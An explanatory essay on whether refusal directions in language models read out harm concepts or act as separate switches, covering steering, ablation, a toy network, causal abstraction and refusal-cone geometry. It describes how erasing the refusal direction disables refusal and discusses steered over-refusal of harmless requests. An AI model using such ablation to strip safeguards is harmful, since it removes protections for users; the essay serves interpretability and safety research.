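# Do refusal directions in language models read out concepts of harm, or act as separate behavioral switches?

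## What a refusal direction is and why its source matters

Developers train chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. When asked to help with a fraud, these models usually apologize and give no help. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in a model's internal activations controls whether it refuses. Researchers now call this the refusal direction, and later work has largely confirmed its control over behavior. They still dispute what determines its value on a given request. The value might follow from the model's concepts of harm, in which case refusals would shift when those concepts shift. Or the direction might work as a switch that is usually set by harm but can also be set by other cues.

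### Inside the network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token position it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer of the network computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. The name for the running vector is the residual stream. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step from one layer to the next as

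$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the activation, the state of the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from position $t$ and the positions before it. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already at position $t$. Since attention only reaches backward, the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request, while the first token carries none about what follows.

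A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. If $r$ is a direction of length one and $x$ is an activation, the dot product $x \cdot r$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$, and later layers can use that number. Sometimes the number tracks a property that a person would recognize. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on truth, in which pushing activations along one direction made models treat false statements as true. A feature is a property that the model represents, usually as a direction. Features can concern the input ("this request is about a weapon") or the coming output ("the reply will open with an apology"), and refusal is hard to interpret largely because the activation at a single token can contain both kinds.

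To pull overlapping features apart, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each dictionary entry, or latent, has its own direction $d_j$ and an activation strength $z_j$, and on any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or another language model labels each latent by looking at the texts that activate it. These labels can be misleading. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) describes a latent in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model whose automatic label concerned protests and law enforcement, although its strongest activations mostly followed words related to death.

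A direction can track a property without affecting what the model does. The usual test is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, $x' = x + \alpha r$, and seeing how the output changes. The strength $\alpha$ has no common scale across models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a strength of 100 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. They looked for the smallest value that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of benign prompts under a threshold. The threshold is needed because strong enough steering makes a model refuse nearly everything.

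### Two places to measure

Before a user's message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. So a few template tokens come between the last word of a request and the first word of the reply.

Studies of refusal measure activations mainly at two positions: the end of the request, which is the last token the user wrote, and the decision position, which is the last template token before the model starts its reply. Both positions can draw on the entire request through attention, so they differ only in the template tokens between them. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, three chat models refused harmful requests more often with the closing template tokens than without them (96% against 59% for Llama 3 8B), which suggests that part of the computation behind a refusal happens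 after the request ends. Studies differ slightly in the exact token they use. Joad and colleagues read Gemma at the template token immediately before the response, whereas *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses the token before the header that marks the assistant's turn.

The recipe for extracting a direction is simple arithmetic. Run a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones through the model, record the activation $h(x)$ for each at a chosen layer and position, average each set, and subtract:

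$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

This subtraction is called the difference in means. Features the two sets share, such as being English questions of moderate length, tend to cancel, leaving the features that differ. A few examples are enough, and Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per set. The subtraction gives the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the decision position.

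This subtraction confounds harm with refusal, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all of the requests in $H$ and answers nearly all of those in $S$. Moving to a different token does not by itself guarantee that either one drops out. Several papers therefore sort the prompts by what the model did. Zhao and colleagues compute their refusal direction as refused requests minus accepted ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which describes a method for steering models away from flat refusals and toward constructive alternatives, uses harmful requests for both sets, some refused and some answered, so that the harmful content should mostly cancel. Zhao and colleagues also cite a result that if the model refused both sets and only the harmfulness of the requests differs, the resulting direction at the decision position may not produce refusals effectively.

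The term "refusal direction" therefore refers to slightly different vectors in different papers. When two studies have conflicting results about what the direction represents, the choice of prompts is one of the first things to check.

### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-source chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at many layers and at each of the closing template tokens, which produced a set of candidate directions. They chose one by testing how well each candidate controlled refusal when they manipulated it, so a direction that only separated the two kinds of request well would not have qualified.

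In nine of the 13 models, the selected direction came from the last template token. In the Llama 3 models, it instead came from the end-of-turn marker directly after the request, one token from where Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness. The term "decision position" therefore describes well where the direction was strongest in most of the models, but it is a convention that doesn't fit all of them.

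In the main experiment, adding the refusal direction to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse them. Lee, Breck and Arditi give an example from Gemma 2 2B. When asked to develop a strategy for hugging a person, the model normally offers friendly advice. With the direction added, it declined, explaining that hugging requires mutual consent and that cultures differ about physical contact. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the direction disabled refusal, so the direction is both necessary and sufficient for the behavior.

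Later work has extended and complicated the finding. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) looked for the same structure in Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which passes a running summary from token to token instead of using attention. A single rigid rotation mapped the refusal representation from a transformer's activation space into Falcon-Mamba's, where it still controlled refusal. Joad and colleagues found several geometrically distinct refusal directions, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

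None of this settles what the direction means. Arditi and colleagues wrote that its meaning "remains unclear", and their method was unlikely to clarify it, since they selected the direction for its effect on refusal. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the siren works, but not that the sensor can detect smoke, because the button bypasses the sensor. Adding a refusal direction likewise bypasses whatever normally sets the direction's value.

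### Three stages, and the one in dispute

Lee, Breck and Arditi sum up the mechanism that the 2024 result suggests in three stages:

1. In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether it should refuse.
2. In the middle layers, the result goes into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across token positions.
3. In the later layers, a strong signal along that direction leads the model to produce refusal text.

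The 2024 paper examined the refusal signal in the middle layers. Lee, Breck and Arditi write that both the computation that produces this signal and its later conversion into text are poorly understood. The debate over readouts and switches is about which properties of a request feed into that computation, and whether the concept of harm is the deciding one.

To find which parts of the network write the refusal signal, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compares the outputs of individual components at the last token with the refusal direction in Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3 4B. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The MLP outputs generally pointed toward refusal about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Several attention heads, however, aligned with refusal on harmful prompts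 and had a similarity of zero or below on harmless ones, most visibly at layer 13 in Phi-4 Mini and at layers 11 and 18 in Qwen3. The paper interprets these results as a constant refusal signal that attention raises or lowers according to content.

If that is correct, the attention heads are where to look for the signal's source, since they bring in information from the request. But the cosine measures only the direction of their output. It would be the same whether that output carries a judgment that the request is harmful or only the presence of an alarming word.

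The boundary between carrying the signal and writing the text may also be less sharp than the three stages imply. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They found a harm direction in the middle of the network that is nearly the same across languages (cosine of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages at layer 11), and steering along it controls refusal. The change that writes the refusal is orthogonal to this direction, comes late, and builds up while the model generates its reply. In this model, at least, no single vector accounts for every step from detecting harm to declining the request.

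### Readout or switch

On the readout view, the refusal direction's value depends entirely on features that represent harms such as fraud, violence or poison, so changing those features changes the value. Zhao and colleagues note that much earlier work assumed something similar, namely that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness and that erasing it makes the model represent the request as harmless. From their own experiments, they argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

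On the switch view, training has tied refusal to whatever cues accompanied harmful requests in the training examples. The concept of harm could well be one of these cues, but so could particular words, a style of phrasing, or the layout of the template. For example, Zhao and colleagues use a question about how to "kill the lights", which contains a violent verb but doesn't ask about violence. If the verb alone can trigger a refusal while the model represents the request as harmless, then the concept of harm does not determine the direction's value.

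The two views usually predict the same behavior, because harmful requests tend to come with familiar cues. Their predictions differ when a model's understanding of harm changes. Suppose a model learns, through further training on medical texts, that a common food additive is poisonous to infants, and someone then asks for a baby-food recipe that contains it. If refusal is a readout, the new knowledge should affect the refusal direction with no extra training in refusing, and the model should decline or at least object. With a separate switch, the model could still supply the recipe despite having learned that the additive is poisonous. Similarly, a model that wrongly treats a harmless hobby as dangerous would stop refusing questions about it after learning that it is safe only if refusal follows the concept of harm.

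The answer determines what developers should repair. When encoding a request changes how a model responds, the encoding may have degraded the model's representation of harm, or it may have left that representation intact and disrupted only how later processing uses it. The first case calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a repair to the readout. Developers cannot distinguish the two cases by refusal rates. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper on how models handle encoded requests, describes an attempt to distinguish them from the model's internals, which did not succeed.

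Reblitz-Richardson asks which of a model's representations determine whether it refuses. For a program of "deep alignment," he writes, the hoped-for answer is that refusal depends broadly on the model's moral representations, the same ones it uses to judge whether an action is right or wrong. Improving the model's moral understanding would then also improve its refusals. If refusal depends on a narrower set of cues, a developer who improves a model's understanding of harm still has to train and test its refusals separately.

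## What it would mean for refusal to be stored separately from knowledge of harm

A skeptic could object that this question is empty because "readout" and "separate" apply too broadly to be informative. Every layer of a transformer computes its output from what earlier layers have written, so the value along the refusal direction always depends on earlier features, and in that sense refusal is always a readout of something. Any two vectors that aren't parallel count as different directions, so nearly every pair of directions in the network is separate.

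The objection is right about how the network computes, but it doesn't address which earlier features cause refusal, and the readout and switch views disagree about that. The word "separate" is ambiguous, though, with at least five possible meanings.

### Five senses of "separate"

Refusal and harm could be separate in having:

1. different directions, so that the two values lie along different vectors
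2. different weights, so that different parts of the network compute them
3. independent control, so that some cue can change refusal while the model's harm value stays the same
4. different content, so that the harm value stands for a fact about the request and the refusal value for something else, such as an instruction to decline
5. different training histories, so that the model learned them at different stages or from different examples

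None of these entails another. In fact, any four can hold while the remaining one fails.

The same vector can have different functions at different token positions. Early layers might write the harm value along it at the end of the request, while other weights, trained later, write a decision to decline along it at the decision position. Harm and refusal can also have different vectors but share weights. Safety training might retune neurons (single units in an MLP) that already help compute harm so that, in a different combination, they also write refusal along a second vector. And a model trained on ordinary text and refusals in a single run would learn harm and refusal together, even if they ended up separate in other respects.

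A refusal direction could be stored separately from a model's knowledge of harm and still have the same content. Suppose a late stage of training adds a second, cruder estimate of harm, which uses different weights, lies along a different vector and responds to wording more than to meaning. If later layers use this estimate the same way they use the original, steering along it will produce refusals, and a researcher may well name it the refusal direction. That direction would still represent harm, as the original estimate does, but less accurately.

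The most important case for the dispute between readouts and switches is one where refusal is separate from knowledge of harm in every way except independent control. In this case, a model learns about harm from ordinary text, and safety training then adds new weights that convert the harm value into an instruction to decline, written along a new vector. Refusal now has its own direction, weights, content and history, but its value depends on harm alone, so it is a readout. Evidence that refusal is separate in those four ways therefore doesn't show that it is a switch.

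To show that refusal is controlled independently of harm, something that occurs in ordinary use, such as a word or a template token, would have to change refusal without changing the model's representation of harm. An experimenter doing this by editing activations isn't enough, because an edit can change the value along one of two non-parallel directions and leave the other value alone, even if refusal is purely a readout of harm. When Zhao and colleagues write that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, they claim both that the two have different directions and that a model's refusals sometimes disagree with its own representation of harm. Only the second claim is relevant to independent control.

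### A toy network

A network with three numbers is enough to show how the usual measurements can mislead. Axis 1 holds $h$, which is 1 when the network represents the request as harmful and 0 when it doesn't. Axis 2 holds $s$, which is 1 when the request contains an alarming word. On axis 3 the network writes

$$r = \max(0,\; a\,h + b\,s - 0.5)$$

and it declines whenever $r$ is above zero. The weights $a$ and $b$ fix how much each cue counts. In network A, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so refusal depends only on harm. In network B, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so refusal depends only on the alarming word.

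Suppose a researcher extracts a refusal direction using typical prompts, in which every harmful request contains an alarming word and no harmless request does. In both networks, harmful requests produce the activation (1, 1, 0.5) and harmless ones produce (0, 0, 0). The difference in means is then (1, 1, 0.5) for both, so the researcher cannot use this vector to tell the networks apart.

Comparing this vector with the harm axis doesn't distinguish the two networks. The vector has length 1.5, so its cosine similarity with the harm axis is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, in both. Harm has no influence on refusal in B, so this overlap would be misleading as evidence that refusal depends on harm. The true refusal axis is at right angles to the harm axis in both networks, even though harm completely controls refusal in A. The angle between two directions therefore doesn't establish whether one depends on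 the other.

Steering has the same limitation. Raising the value on axis 3 makes both networks refuse, and holding it at zero makes both comply. If the researcher instead adds the whole extracted vector before the network computes $r$, both refuse again, A because its harm value has risen and B because its alarming-word value has. The networks come apart only on requests where the two cues disagree:

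| Request | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ in A | $r$ in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful request | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "How do I kill the lights?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful request in polite wording | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Request involving a new substance, before the model learns it is toxic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same request afterward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

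The last two rows give numbers for the earlier example of the poisonous food additive. Once the model learns that the additive is poisonous, A starts to refuse and B keeps answering.

A balanced set of prompts would have revealed the difference from the start. If the researcher had used equal numbers of all four combinations of $h$ and $s$, and subtracted the average activation on accepted requests from the average on refused ones, A would have given (1, 0, 0.5) and B would have given (0, 1, 0.5). The result would still be only a correlation, and in a real model a third cue that accompanies harm could be responsible. But it would rule out the alarming word as the explanation in A.

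A and B are also extreme cases. Any pair of weights that add up to 1 gives the same difference vector on the typical prompts. With $a = b = 0.5$, the network refuses only when both cues are present, so it answers both the question about the lights and the polite harmful request. With $a = b = 1$, either cue is enough to make it refuse. Real models may well be mixtures of this kind, in which case "readout" and "switch" are the ends of a range.

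The last two rows of the table assume that the new knowledge changes $h$ but not $s$. Either assumption could fail in a real model. Texts about a poison contain many warnings, so training on them might make the substance's name an alarming word, and B would begin to refuse as well. Or the model might learn to state that the substance is toxic without its harm value rising when it reads a recipe, in which case even A would supply the recipe.

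### Criteria for inheriting meaning from a concept

Refusal gets its meaning from the concept of harm, in the causal sense that matters to developers, to the extent that it meets four criteria.

The concept has to mediate, or carry, the effect of the request on refusal. To test this with interchange patching, a researcher runs the model on a harmless request but replaces the harm value with the one from a harmful request. If harm mediates, the model should refuse even though the request is still worded the same. The reverse test changes the request but holds the harm value fixed, and refusal should not change. Network A passes both tests and Network B fails both. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that patching, steering and several other methods are all interventions on the variables of a causal model. An advantage of patching here is that it sets harm to a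 value it actually takes on some input, whereas strong steering can push a value beyond anything the network normally produces.

Refusal also has to follow the concept of harm when surface cues point the other way. This can be tested behaviorally with contrasting prompts, such as harmless questions with violent verbs and harmful requests in mild language. But behavior alone isn't enough, because refusal has to be compared with the model's own assessment of harm, which may be wrong. A model that refuses to help "kill the lights" may have represented the request as violent, in which case its refusal still followed the concept.

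A further requirement is that few other causes can set refusal. The network with $a = b = 1$ shows why mediation doesn't establish this. Raising its harm value on an ordinary harmless request makes it refuse, as the readout view predicts, but it still refuses a typical harmful request when the harm value is lowered, because the alarming word keeps $r$ above zero. Researchers can look for other causes with gradient attribution, which estimates how strongly each upstream feature affects refusal, and then intervene on the features with the highest scores. How many other causes to allow is a matter of judgment. Chat models also decline things they cannot do, and it would be odd to call refusal a switch for that reason alone.

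Finally, refusal has to change when the model revises its concept of harm. This can fail even when the other criteria hold. Suppose safety training gives a model a second set of weights that reproduces its harm values at that time, and refusal depends on this copy. The copied and current values agree on every request the model could already judge. A harm direction extracted from such requests will include both, so patching along it will change refusal, and no contrasting prompt will expose the difference. The two values differ only when the model learns something new, such as that a new substance is toxic. The current harm value for requests about the substance then rises, but the copied value doesn't, so the model keeps answering them.

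Concept-revision experiments teach a model something new about what is harmful, such as that a particular substance is dangerous, without giving it examples of refusal. They then check its refusals. For the result to be very informative, the researcher has to confirm that the harm value rose on the test requests and that the model isn't just reacting to the substance's name.

### The problem of convenient labels

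All four criteria assume that a researcher can tell which value in the network is the concept of harm. A skeptic can challenge this assumption by pointing out that, on the typical prompts, axis 2 in network B is 1 for exactly the harmful requests, so we could label that axis "harm" and call B a readout.

The best-developed treatment of this problem comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm. On the readout view of refusal, the algorithm has two steps: work out from the request whether it is harmful, then refuse if it is. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm. Implementation requires a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a matching translation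 $\omega$ for interventions, such that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, a researcher who intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome must get the same answer as one who translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm.

This is stricter than a correlation because it also covers what would happen under interventions. But it may still be too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, showing that every network implements every algorithm if nothing restricts the translation. The network only has to perform the task correctly, be large enough, and have roughly invertible layers. The charge of emptiness therefore returns and is more serious. If any translation is allowed, "refusal is a readout of harm" is true of practically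 any network that refuses the right requests, including ones that respond only to alarming words.

The translations in the theorem are extremely contrived, and Sutter and colleagues failed to learn them with multi-layer networks. Research on refusal also rules out most of them by considering only directions, which are linear. That restriction has some support, since in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, a simple rotation of the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm that psychologists had proposed. But the restriction doesn't solve the problem with B, because labeling axis 2 "harm" is about as simple as a linear translation can be.

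Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its permissive notion of implementation, but they deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. Researchers observe only a small sample of what a system does, and they want to predict its behavior on new inputs and after further learning. For example, a child might be able to tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If the child is comparing relations, the ability should extend to arrows that point up or down. A child who fails with arrows doesn't represent sameness in general, but at best sameness within some limited range.

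By this argument, testing what a refusal direction represents requires the contrasting prompts. The label "harm" fits axis 2 in network B only as long as harm and alarming words coincide. It gives the wrong prediction for the lights, the polite harmful request and the newly toxic substance, while the same label on axis 1 in network A gives the right prediction for all three. Revision also belongs among the criteria because one of the purposes for which Geiger and colleagues want explanations is to predict what a system will do after further learning.

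More powerful tools for locating a concept in a network can more easily find a pattern that exists only in the prompts they were fitted to. A harm direction that works on one safety dataset must therefore also work on others before anyone can treat it as the concept of harm.

### From philosophical conditions to experiments

Another approach to the labeling problem uses the criteria philosophers usually set for a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three of these criteria into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

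Harding tests for information with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from activations and must succeed on inputs they didn't see in training. To test for use, the researcher reduces the information about the property, leaves other information roughly intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher finds a case where the model made a mistake, moves the activation toward the correct value, and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting that one property should fix the judgment.

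The test for misrepresentation separates two kinds of over-refusal (refusing a harmless request) that look the same in the model's output. When a model refuses to help "kill the lights", a researcher can lower the model's harm value for the request to that of an ordinary harmless request. If the refusal disappears, the model had probably misjudged the request. If the harm value was already low, the refusal must come from some other cue.

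Harding's requirement that everything else stay the same is the hardest to meet. In her example, a researcher removes information about whether a noun is singular or plural, and the model no longer prefers the right form of the verb. This result is evidence that the model uses number only if the edit didn't also scramble the model's analysis of the sentence's structure. The same problem arises with refusal. Subtracting the vector (1, 1, 0.5) from network B before it computes $r$ removes the traces of both harm and the alarming word. B stops refusing, and a careless researcher would attribute the change to removing the trace of harm.

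If two properties always go together in the data, no edit can hold one fixed and change the other. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. One remedy, which she credits to a referee, is to experiment on a subset of inputs where one property occurs without the other.

Her account is also relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) grants that this choice suits her practical aims but argues that it sacrifices too much generality. For example, if the task is to refuse the prompts on a standard safety test, then axis 2 in network B carries information about harm and the network uses it. If the task also includes the lights, the axis doesn't carry that information reliably. A claim that a model's refusals use its representation of harm therefore needs to specify which requests it covers.

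*Representation in large language models* also rejects the misrepresentation condition as part of a general account, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success within a particular task. Whether or not one accepts the condition, a crude harm signal could be wrong about most unusual requests and still help a model do well on a benchmark of familiar ones.

### Can an instruction to refuse describe a request?

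So far, the "meaning" of refusal has been shorthand for what causes it, but philosophers would separate the two. The refusal direction makes a model do something, and it isn't obvious that a state of that kind can also represent a fact, such as a request being harmful.

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) illustrates the difference between descriptive and directive representations with a grocery list, an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. If the list is an inventory of what someone has bought, it is descriptive, and a mismatch with the bag means the list is wrong. If it is a shopping list, it is directive, and a mismatch means the shopper got the wrong things. If the refusal direction is purely directive, it cannot be false. When a model refuses a request to help "kill the lights", the refusal would be unhelpful, but the direction behind it would not have misdescribed anything.

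The case for reading refusal directions as purely directive, or as not representations at all, draws on Ward (2026), *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Many states that shape behavior don't represent anything, and Ward calls these triggers. For example, a motor neuron's firing makes a muscle contract, but it would be strange to say that it represents the command to contract, because its causal role explains everything it does. On her view, a directive state counts as a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviors as circumstances require. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex would qualify if it produces grasping with whatever combination of fingers the object requires.

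By this standard, the refusal direction might be a trigger. If it only started a stock apology, saying that it means something wouldn't help explain its effects. But when steering made Gemma 2 2B refuse to explain how to hug someone, the model gave a reason about consent that fit the request, which suggests a more flexible effect. Still, it's unclear whether two differently worded refusals are two behaviors or one. Ward faces the same problem with the heart, since nobody thinks it represents anything merely because it can beat at 80 or 90 beats per minute. She sketches two ways to decide how finely to divide up behavior and doesn't claim that either is complete. Even if the refusal direction passed her test, it would represent only an outcome to bring about. Any description of the request would belong to the harm direction upstream.

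Some philosophers' work on signaling games supports a similar conclusion, based on how later stages use a signal. In these games, a sender observes the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signal. The signal counts as an order if the receiver always responds in the same way, and as a report if the response depends on the situation. A model can use its harm value to answer a question about safety, add a warning or decline, so that value looks like a report. The refusal value looks like an order because it leads so reliably to one kind of reply. Ward points out that this work assumes the signal is a representation, which is what she wants to establish.

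Millikan makes the best argument on the other side. She thinks some simple representations describe and direct at once, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her main example is a hen's food call. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs. But it can perform that function only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also describes. The call leads straight to action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, combining it with a wish to eat and drawing a conclusion. Millikan argues that this makes the call more primitive than a pure description or a pure command.

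Millikan holds that the function of such a signal is whatever effect has led to its continued reproduction. Training plausibly plays the corresponding role in a language model, although Harding notes that it is hard to say exactly which process counts, since pretraining and later tuning have different objectives. Safety training strengthened the refusal signal because refusing harmful requests scored well. The signal would then stand for harm as the hen's call stands for food, and a refusal signal on a harmless request would be false, like a call with no food nearby. Frequent over-refusal would not count against this reading. Millikan observes that the eyeblink reflex has the function of protecting the eye, even though it may fire uselessly many times for each time it does so.

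Training rewarded the model for declining the requests that developers or raters wanted it to decline. Where those requests differ from the harmful ones, the refusal signal might mean something closer to "against the rules" than to "harmful". The signal might also describe the reply instead of the request. Millikan suggests that human intentions are pushmi-pullyu representations, because an intention both guides an action and lets a person plan around the fact that it will happen. A refusal signal at the decision position could likewise both guide the refusal and represent that "this reply will be a refusal", which involves no judgment of harm.

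Some philosophers doubt that the category is useful. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, then theories like Millikan's, which derive content from function, imply that all representations do. In that case, showing that the refusal direction does both would not distinguish it from other representations.

Even if Millikan's side is right, the dispute about readouts and switches remains open. Her theory assigns content by history, and the two toy networks can have the same history. If harm and alarming words always coincided in training, then training reinforced the refusal signal in both networks because it led them to decline harmful requests. Both signals would then mean something like "this is harmful, so decline", even though harm never affects the signal in B. A developer couldn't tell from that content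 whether the model will object to a recipe after learning that one of its ingredients is poisonous.

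## The geometry and make-up of the refusal direction

Much of the evidence that refusal is separate from harm starts with researchers extracting a direction for each and computing the cosine between them. Researchers have since used similar comparisons to study how many directions control refusal and what features make them up.

### The angle between harm and refusal

In Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. For comparison, they measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the model's activations on new requests, which averaged 0.57 for requests it refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted. The 0.1 is low by that standard, but the standard is rough because it compares activations with a direction, not two directions with each other.

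The cosine between two directions can also be compared with what chance would produce. Two random vectors with 4,096 components, the size of Llama 2 7B's activations, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which raises the figure. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same uneven spread in OLMo-3, a model with activations of the same size, and 95% of their cosines fell below 0.070. So a cosine of 0.1 between the refusal and harmfulness directions is probably more than coincidence, but it is far too small for them to be the same direction.

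The cosine between the harm and refusal directions also changes with depth, which the average does not show. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to activate the two directions together, reports the cosine at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It peaks around layer 12 of 32 and is lowest in layers 20 to 28. Joad and colleagues steered refusal at layer 16 of the closely related Llama 3 8B, so the directions differ most at layers that may come after refusal has been determined. This pattern could well arise if refusal is a readout of harm, with the middle layers computing refusal from harm and the later layers turning it into words. But a separate switch could produce the same pattern if a shared cue, such as alarming words, dominated both directions in the middle layers.

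The harmfulness and refusal directions come from different tokens, but Chua and colleagues have evidence that position alone does not explain the gap between them. They extracted a second pair of directions from the model's replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. Subtracting the average for benign replies from the average for harmful replies gave a harmfulness direction, and subtracting the average for harmful replies from the average for refusals gave a refusal direction. At layer 12, all four directions overlap. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still align with each other, as do the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles to the refusal directions. If position alone explained the gap, the two harmfulness directions should have diverged too. The researchers found the same structure in all five model families they tested.

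The two reply directions are nearly at right angles, but this doesn't mean that they have nothing in common. Both are calculated from the average activation on harmful replies, but one adds it and the other subtracts it, which lowers their cosine. If the averages for refusals, harmful replies and benign replies were all equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5.

Zhao and colleagues also extracted separate directions for different categories of risk. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did, so refusal seems to compress many kinds of harm into a more uniform signal. This would happen if a single decision drew on several harm concepts, but also if training had taught the model one standard way to decline.

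### How many directions control refusal

The difference in means yields one direction for each layer and position, so it cannot show whether others would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. They started from random vectors and adjusted them by gradient descent until the vectors could induce or suppress refusal with little other effect on replies to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones.

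A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that are never negative:

$$\left\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i b_i \;:\; \beta_i \ge 0\right\}$$

excluding the zero vector. In three dimensions, it looks like the space inside the corner of a room, with the basis vectors running along the three edges. Negative weights could include directions that weaken refusal, so the definition rules them out. The basis vectors are at right angles to each other, which prevents the search from returning the same direction several times.

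Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and checking how well each one controlled refusal. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As a cone's dimension rose, its weakest directions controlled refusal less well, but the decline was smaller in larger Qwen models. They suggest this is because larger models have activations with more dimensions, 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

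A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions, so a four- or five-dimensional cone doesn't show that these models have four or five refusal mechanisms. Suppose that later layers compute one number, $w \cdot x$, and the model refuses whenever it exceeds a threshold. Let $w = (1,1,1,1,1)/\sqrt{5}$. The five axes are at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of about 0.45 with $w$. Steering far enough along any of them, or any combination with non-negative weights, raises $w \cdot x$ above the threshold and makes the model refuse. These directions form a five-dimensional cone, even though the model has only one detector.

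Erasing a direction is a harder test than steering in this example. If an activation points along $w$, erasing one axis lowers $w \cdot x$ by only a fifth, which would stop a refusal only if $w \cdot x$ was already close to the threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues required their directions to pass both the steering and erasure tests, so their cones are better evidence of several mechanisms than steering alone would be.

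They also tested whether directions at right angles are independent in practice. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual difference-in-means direction, then erased one and tracked the other through the network. In the later layers, activations had a smaller component along the other direction too, because the network's nonlinear steps had linked the two.

This led them to a stricter definition. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$,

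$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{u}, v)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{v}$ is the activation when $v$ has been erased throughout the network. In words, intervening on one direction doesn't change how strongly the model expresses the other. By adding a penalty for violations to their search, Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this definition, though each new one was usually weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several together had a larger effect than intervening on one. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

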